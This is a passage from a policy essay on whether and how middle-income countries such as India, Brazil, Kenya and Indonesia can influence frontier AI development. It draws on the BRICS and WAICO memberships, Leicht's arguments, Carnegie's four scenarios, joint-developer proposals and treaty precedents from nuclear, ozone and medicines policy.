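Competition between American and Chinese suppliers gives a large buyer a chance to make demands. Indonesia, for example, could tell an American consortium that a Chinese company was also bidding, and ask for early access to new models so that its own testers could try them in Indonesian. The consortium might agree in order to win a national contract, but it would have much less reason to agree for a small buyer such as Lesotho.

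### What countries gain from being courted

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a theory of how middle-income countries gain influence, starting from the difficulty of understanding frontier models. Even someone with full access to a model's weights can't reliably explain why it gave a particular answer. Regulators have long approved medicines on the basis of trials without always knowing how the drugs work, and governments will likewise have to judge AI through audits, certificates and disclosure.

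The next step concerns trust. The United States and China can't easily check each other's claims about their models, and each has reason to doubt an audit by the other. A third country with good technical institutions and ties to both could certify models, or find terms that both sets of rules can accept. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and describes three strategies for them:

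1. *Delay and hedging.* The country puts off commitments and keeps more than one supplier.
2. *Selective alignment.* It sides with one power on some matters and with the other, or neither, on the rest.
3. *Normative intermediation.* It helps to develop standards and procedures that rival governments can both live with.

Tran compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and concludes that these strategies help them keep their freedom of action, build trust and influence how institutions develop. The comparison helps explain how brokerage works, but all three countries were chosen because they fit the theory. A study that also included countries that had hedged without benefiting would give a better estimate of how often hedging succeeds.

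Among the swing states, only India is middle-income. This is largely because a swing state is defined as having both technological capacity and room for manoeuvre, and capacity usually costs money. South Korea makes memory chips that the American industry needs, and Singapore has led two of the international joint tests. India has a lower income per head than either but can make up for it with its size and its engineers. Most middle-income countries have room for manoeuvre but little in AI that either superpower needs.

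India has kept its options open by chairing BRICS, joining the American-led Pax Silica, and staying out of both WAICO and the September call. There is no public evidence that this approach has changed any rule on frontier models. To act as a go-between on testing, India would need an institute that both sides trusted, and its current institute still lacks a formal constitution.

South Africa also has a credibility problem. Its government withdrew its draft AI policy in April after at least six of the 67 academic references proved to be fabricated, according to SAIIA. The department that drafted it had used AI and had not checked the result.

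The superpowers may also not need a go-between, since they agreed in September to set up their own channel for discussing AI incidents. A country hoping to carry messages between them would have to offer something more, such as inspecting data centres on its own territory.

### Whose agenda do the numbers serve?

The main objection to BRICS and WAICO is that middle-income countries give China their support and get little influence in return. Chatham House thinks China's strategy is to court Global South countries and use them to help set international norms. Basu expects China to build agreement inside WAICO first and then coordinate members' positions at the UN. On this view, Kenya, for example, would help China with its UN vote and get some training and a cheaper AI model in return.

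China would also benefit commercially. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that a country that sets standards can help its companies keep an advantage in world markets. Their concern is American leadership. Middle-income countries such as Indonesia should worry instead about a technical standard that only Chinese products met, since it would make switching suppliers expensive.

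Membership has not made these countries follow China on everything. The table shows how several middle-income countries have combined their memberships.

| Country | BRICS member | Signed the WAICO agreement | Signed the September call at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes |
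| Pakistan | No | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, three of the five middle-income countries that signed the September call, had joined WAICO two months earlier. They were thus willing to ask for mandatory testing and independent evaluation without China, though they risked little by doing so. Acting without China will be harder for them when it actively opposes a proposal they support.

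Basu argued in May that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. The signatures in July made that claim out of date, but Basu still looks right on the broader point that many of these governments want Chinese technology and are also interested in human rights safeguards and in working with Europe or the United States. Cai and Guan, writing from a Chinese university, also doubt that the Global South will become a third pole in AI governance. They expect looser cooperation on affordable computing power, open models, local-language data and AI in public services, a list that does not include frontier testing.

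China will need its partners' support in 2027, when it takes over the BRICS presidency and governments will try to agree on common understandings at the UN dialogue in New York in May. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa could ask for access to Chinese models before release in return for their support. If they give their support without getting anything in return, the critics will have a stronger case.

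## Should they try to influence frontier development at all?

If Brazil spends part of 2027 asking for early access to Chinese models, it will need engineers who could otherwise be protecting Brazilian hospitals from hackers. Some people who take the dangers of frontier AI seriously think the hospitals should come first, because countries without frontier developers can do almost nothing about how others build the models. Others think that trying takes so few resources that even a small chance of success justifies it.

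### The case for concentrating on home

In January 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, made the best-known case for giving up on influencing frontier development. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* addresses AI safety advocates and their funders rather than governments. He thinks they try to use middle powers to influence Washington and Beijing, and that this doesn't work.

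Leicht's main evidence is the EU's AI Act, the most serious attempt so far to bind foreign developers. The EU has delayed enforcement several times. If a rule becomes a real burden, he expects the developer to enlist the American government, whose retaliation European leaders fear. He has even less hope for UN calls for "red lines", because he sees no way Washington would let other countries dictate what American companies may build.

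Leicht also thinks this kind of leverage weakens over time. A large market spreads its rules abroad most easily when mid-level officials write them and few politicians notice. AI is now too prominent for that, and the American government watches closely for foreign rules that affect its companies.

He thinks that trying to influence frontier development anyway does harm, because it lets American opponents dismiss AI safety as a European import and makes advocates look, in their own countries, as if they want to use the nation's scarce influence on a global mission. He considers only one proposal honest about what real leverage would take. It comes from the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, and it would have middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He thinks no government would agree to it.

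Leicht would rather see advocates help these countries prepare for AI whose development they can't control. Criminals may misuse new models first where governments are least ready. AI may also move income from local workers to American companies, which the workers' government can't easily tax. And if AI spreads unevenly, a country with a temporary military advantage may be tempted to attack. Advocates could work on all three problems without OpenAI's cooperation.

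Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* is mainly about rich countries. It describes middle powers as advanced economies, which leaves out Kenya and Indonesia. His doubts about leverage apply even more strongly to middle-income countries, since Brazil is unlikely to succeed where the EU has failed. His remedy applies less well to them, because he expects European rearmament to pay for some of the new defences and Kenya has no comparable budget.

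Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In the version published by the Foundation for American Innovation, they add that middle powers, unlike the least developed nations, have functioning economies and bureaucracies to transform. Many middle-income countries fall between these two groups. A tax office in Jakarta could probably start using a good model within a year, but an office that still keeps its records on paper would first have to digitize them.

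In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht concedes that large parts of the "left-behind world" would have some leverage if they all passed rules that slowed the spread of AI, which supports the case for trying to influence frontier development. Middle-income countries have more of this leverage than Canada because they have billions of potential users between them, but they would have to act together to use it.

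### The case for trying anyway

Supporters of engagement argue that advocates face little competition in middle-income countries. Hundreds of lobbyists and researchers try to influence AI policy in Washington and Brussels, but very few write to a ministry in Maseru or Kuala Lumpur. One well-argued submission there can change how officials understand a risk. Voting at the UN also takes few extra resources, because the countries' diplomats are already in New York.

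Supporters also point out that some middle-income countries have experience hosting international talks. Indonesia hosted the 1955 Bandung conference, a forerunner of the Non-Aligned Movement, and Colombia hosted talks that led to the Cartagena Protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms. A government that both rich and poor countries trust could be useful if talks on frontier AI broke down.

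Part of this case is compatible with Leicht's. A submission to a ministry is most likely to affect how the police use facial recognition or how an agency decides who gets benefits, which is the kind of deployment he wants people to work on. The two sides disagree only about whether the ministry should spend time on what happens inside OpenAI or Moonshot.

A low chance of success doesn't by itself rule out trying to influence frontier development. Suppose four officials cost a government $400,000 a year and have a one-in-a-hundred chance of persuading developers to test their models in ten more languages. If those languages have 300 million speakers, the attempt may well be worth it. Leicht anticipates this argument and answers that the same people and money would do more good elsewhere. Supporters of engagement therefore need to show that it would do more good than, say, hiring four more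 people at the country's cybersecurity agency.

Some funders support engagement. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how middle powers can make AI safer. It suggests they could serve as independent evaluators or as neutral parties who verify agreements. Leicht is one of its advisers, so the camps are less separate than his essay implies. But the countries the call names as examples, including Britain and Singapore, are all high-income.

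Much of the writing on leverage has the same bias and is mostly about getting access to models. Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers should help the United States against China and insist on continued access to frontier AI in return. It has in mind Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, proposes that middle powers pool their bargaining strength for the same purpose.

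In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra argues that Europe would give up too much if it offered American cloud companies incentives on energy and permits in exchange for frontier models. Brazil, which already offers data centres tax relief, faces a similar choice. It can probably use a concession only once, so if it trades one for access to a model, it will need something else to offer for a safety test in Portuguese.

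### Four futures, seen from poorer countries

The value of influence may depend on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Sam Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026), bases four scenarios on the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", its term for how far the best systems are ahead of free or inexpensive ones.

Recent events give middle-income countries a reason to try to influence frontier development. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, a US directive in June cut off all foreign access. The US government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later lifted both restrictions.

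The Carnegie paper is aimed largely at American allies. It describes "Chokepoint World" as fast progress with a large gap, and the names of the other three worlds suggest the remaining combinations. The last column of the table is an inference about what each world would mean for a country such as Kenya or Indonesia.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Likely position of a poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
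| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Cut off from the best models, with little to bargain with |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Dependent on Washington's ranking, but with time to improve its place |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Able to get strong models cheaply, as are criminals; short of time to adapt |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Able to gain a good deal by using ordinary models well |

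In the Chokepoint World scenario, a small group of companies builds systems that others can't copy, and Washington restricts who may use them. Winter-Levy advises countries to control something the AI supply chain needs, which is valuable in almost every scenario. Taiwan is the model, because it still benefits from its investments in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

Taiwan was much poorer then, which is encouraging for Malaysia or Viet Nam. But a country that copied Taiwan now might not reach a comparable position until the 2040s. Minerals and data-centre sites have so far given no country a say over frontier safety.

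Tiered Access may already be taking shape. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that American developers and officials might ration their best models because they want to stop rivals from training on the outputs, fear misuse, and may run short of computing power. Selling only to trusted customers and giving Americans priority would help with all three problems. The US chip rule of 2025, since abandoned, had no middle-income country in its top tier.

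If free models are close behind those of today's leading companies, influence over those companies achieves less. Suppose Kenya persuaded OpenAI to fix a flaw that let people extract instructions for a pathogen in Swahili. If a developer that had not accepted the same rule released a free model with the same flaw four months later, the fix would have protected people for only those four months. Kenya would therefore need good disease surveillance even if it secured the fix.

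In the two worlds with a large gap, a few developers control the dangerous capabilities, so a rule that binds them protects everyone for longer. But a poorer country also has the least to offer those developers in these two worlds.

### Could several countries build a frontier model together?

A country might escape this problem by co-owning a frontier developer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with significant talent, data and computing power that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They would share the costs, train models together and license the results. Precedents include CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus.

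Abecassis and colleagues expect this to turn members from rule-takers into rule-makers. This is plausible because the member governments would oversee the company that trains and tests the model. They could order a safety test instead of asking a foreign company for one. They would start at the last of the five steps, but only for their own developer.

The obvious difficulty is cost. The blueprint projects that the cost of hardware for a leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, and the cost of a single leading training run from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. A frontier programme needs many runs. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht estimated that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

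In 2024, India's government approved just over $1.2 billion to fund its national AI programme for five years. A 1 per cent share of Leicht's project would cost four times as much. India might still find the money if it thought its security was at stake, but few other middle-income countries could.

They might not need to join as full members. The blueprint allows different levels of participation, from founding members to research partners, and countries could contribute data, talent or computing power as well as cash. India has the engineers to qualify as a bridge power, and its former principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, is one of the 29 authors. Kenya could supply Swahili data and the people to check it.

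Brazil, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are associate members of CERN and pay less than full members. Their scientists can work there and their companies can bid for contracts, but the countries have no vote in its council. These terms are good for their physicists. A vote would matter more at an AI developer run the same way, because its council might have to decide whether to release a model that had failed a test.

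Even the founding members would need American permission for the chips. In October 2025 the rest of the G7 had about 7 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States, according to the blueprint's figures. Leicht expects Washington to resist, particularly if the partners planned to publish a model only four months behind the best. Releasing it would make dangerous capabilities available to everyone and undercut the American companies that had just spent heavily on their own models.

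A joint developer could also add another competitor to a race that is already hard to control. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would compete on reliability and attract researchers who care about safety. It might, but governments that had spent $500 billion would be under great pressure to release something.

### Three times that weaker states bargained

Writers who are hopeful about middle-income countries' influence can point to treaties on other subjects. Weaker states have changed international rules on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and medicines, each time because stronger states wanted something from them.

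#### Nuclear weapons in Latin America, 1967

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba put Latin America in danger from a war between other countries. Its governments wanted to keep such weapons out and wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use them against the region. These governments could refuse to host foreign weapons, and some could have tried to build their own.

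The members of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Mexico had done most to promote, agreed not to make nuclear weapons or let any other country station them on their territory. By 1979 all five recognised nuclear powers had ratified a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them, which is step four, adoption by the builders. Step five is much harder to show, because the nuclear powers kept their arsenals and had no known plans to bomb Mexico. The treaty also suited the United States, which did not want more Soviet missiles nearby.

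Middle-income countries could ban certain AI training runs on their territory. But no leading developer is known to train its largest models in these countries, so they would be banning something nobody had asked to do there. Distance also matters less for AI than for nuclear weapons. Soviet missiles in Cuba alarmed the United States partly because they were so close, whereas someone can use a model in California to attack a bank in Lagos.

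The promise not to attack would carry over to AI better. Countries without frontier AI could ask the United States and China to promise not to use AI agents against their hospitals and power grids. This promise would be easier to give because neither country would have to train its models differently, but it would not protect against accidents or criminals.

#### The ozone fund, 1990

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. India and China, both low-income countries then, stayed out. They wanted the rich countries, which had caused most of the damage, to pay for the switch to substitutes.

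India and China had a strong bargaining position. Together they had well over a third of the world's people, most of whom did not yet own a refrigerator. If their factories had met the demand for refrigerators with CFCs, they would have offset much of the reduction other countries were making.

In June 1990, governments meeting in London created a fund to help developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. They agreed to provide $160 million over the first three years, and up to $80 million more if India and China joined the protocol. The United States had opposed new money until shortly before the meeting. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries got half the seats on the committee that runs the fund. The fund has since spent billions of dollars, including on helping factories replace products that used these chemicals.

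This is the best of the three precedents. The extra $80 million was tied to two named countries, so it's hard to argue that the terms would have been the same without them. The factories' conduct also changed (step five).

But India and China could withhold restraint only because they were able to cause the damage themselves. Middle-income countries other than China can't train a frontier model, so promising not to train one gives them little leverage at present. India may be able to train one some years from now. Countries that host data centres might gain similar leverage sooner if the United States and China limited training at home.

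The Montreal Protocol also had the advantage that chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs at a profit. Nobody has a safe substitute for frontier models that would earn OpenAI as much.

#### Patents and medicines, 2001

The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires most of its members to grant patents on medicines. By 2001, millions of people in Africa had HIV, and the patented drugs to treat it cost more than $10,000 per patient per year in rich countries. Brazil, India, South Africa and other developing countries wanted confirmation that they could override patents to protect public health.

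The WTO decides by consensus, so developing countries could block the new round of trade talks that the United States and the EU badly wanted to launch in Doha that November. They also had another supplier, the Indian company Cipla, which had offered to sell aid groups a year's treatment for about $350. Campaigners had embarrassed the drug companies, and after that autumn's anthrax attacks in the United States, officials there had threatened to override a patent themselves.

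Ministers in Doha declared that the WTO's patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health, and confirmed that each member could license others to make a patented drug. Brazil used this power in 2007 for an HIV medicine. Countries without drug factories benefited less, because they had to wait until 2003 for a procedure for importing drugs made under these licenses, and only Rwanda completed a purchase under it in its first two decades.

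Two of these conditions are partly present for AI. Chinese open-weight models are a cheap alternative, as Indian medicines were, but they help with access and may make safety worse. The G20 works by consensus, so India and Brazil can withhold their support when Britain seeks agreement on AI there in 2027. But the United States, which wanted the Doha talks to succeed, opposes global governance of AI and might welcome a refusal by India.

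The Doha declaration also addressed what governments could do at home, not how drug companies should develop or test their products. An AI version might confirm that trade rules allow any country to require safety tests before a model goes on sale. Brazil could cite it against the next American complaint about digital trade. It might not prevent a tariff, but it would give other governments a reason to side with Brazil.

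### Where the two sides really disagree

Both sides accept that middle-income countries are weak and that frontier AI may harm them. They part over three predictions.

#### How long will the gap last?

Leicht told 80,000 Hours in June that he expected open models, then about four months behind the best ones, to fall further behind. Leading developers use their own models to build the next ones, and rivals find it harder to learn from models they can't see. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only increase.

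In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated the lag at three months for some open models in certain capabilities, but at more than six months for open models generally. Such comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

If the gap stays at a few months, Leicht's advice to build defences looks right for most middle-income governments, because dangerous capabilities will soon reach anyone with enough chips. A widening gap would only partly favour his opponents, because it makes rules for the leading developers more valuable but leaves poorer countries less able to influence them. These countries would do best to ask for a place in testing now, while American and Chinese companies still compete for their business. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that Washington has a reason to listen, since its lead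 gives it only a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads.

#### Will the United States and China bargain?

If the United States and China never agree to limit frontier AI, they will need no neutral inspectors or mediators. The signs in late 2026 are mixed. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. But nothing significant came of their presidents' meeting with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November, according to Gideon Rachman's column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026).

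*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown, while the country's technology and policy experts are sceptical rather than opposed. Leicht thinks even an equal slowdown would favour China, which is catching up in chips, while the American strategy depends on reaching advanced AI first. If he is right, Washington would want concessions that Beijing is unlikely to make.

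Governments may also be the wrong focus. Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private companies are writing the rules of the AI era. Leicht himself recommends that middle powers make deals with companies, trading data-centre capacity for the same models that Americans can buy. Malaysia could try this, and also ask for a safety test, without waiting for a summit.

An AI agreement between the United States and China seems unlikely in the next year, but a serious accident could change that quickly. Middle-income countries that wait for a treaty before deciding what they want will probably have to accept terms the two governments have already written. India and China, by contrast, had made their demands clear before the 1990 London meeting on the Montreal Protocol.

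Middle-income countries would also have to stay united. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, argued in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* He has an interest in convincing them of this, but Kenya, Nigeria and India took different positions in September, which suggests he has a point.

#### Do defence and diplomacy need the same people?

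Leicht's trade-off concerns the talent, money and credibility of safety advocates, but for a government the scarce resource is officials who understand AI. India has enough of them to work on both international rules and domestic problems such as fraud and hospital software. If a ministry has only two, sending one to Geneva for a week halves the staff available for domestic work. A country in that position should probably skip most AI meetings and let the African Union or a larger neighbour speak for it.

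But the two jobs overlap more than Leicht allows. Attackers and software flaws cross borders, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger working together. Defenders also need to know what the next model can do. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that frontier companies hold most of this knowledge, so a government may have to negotiate for it. India's talks in July about access to Anthropic's model served both purposes.

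Influencing frontier development and protecting people at home overlap most in testing. A Kenyan official who grades an agent's answers to a fraud task in Swahili is helping to write an international test, and is also learning which scams will soon target Kenyans' mobile-money accounts. That knowledge makes the work worthwhile even if no developer reads the results. Negotiating the wording of a declaration that the United States won't sign doesn't bring a similar benefit.
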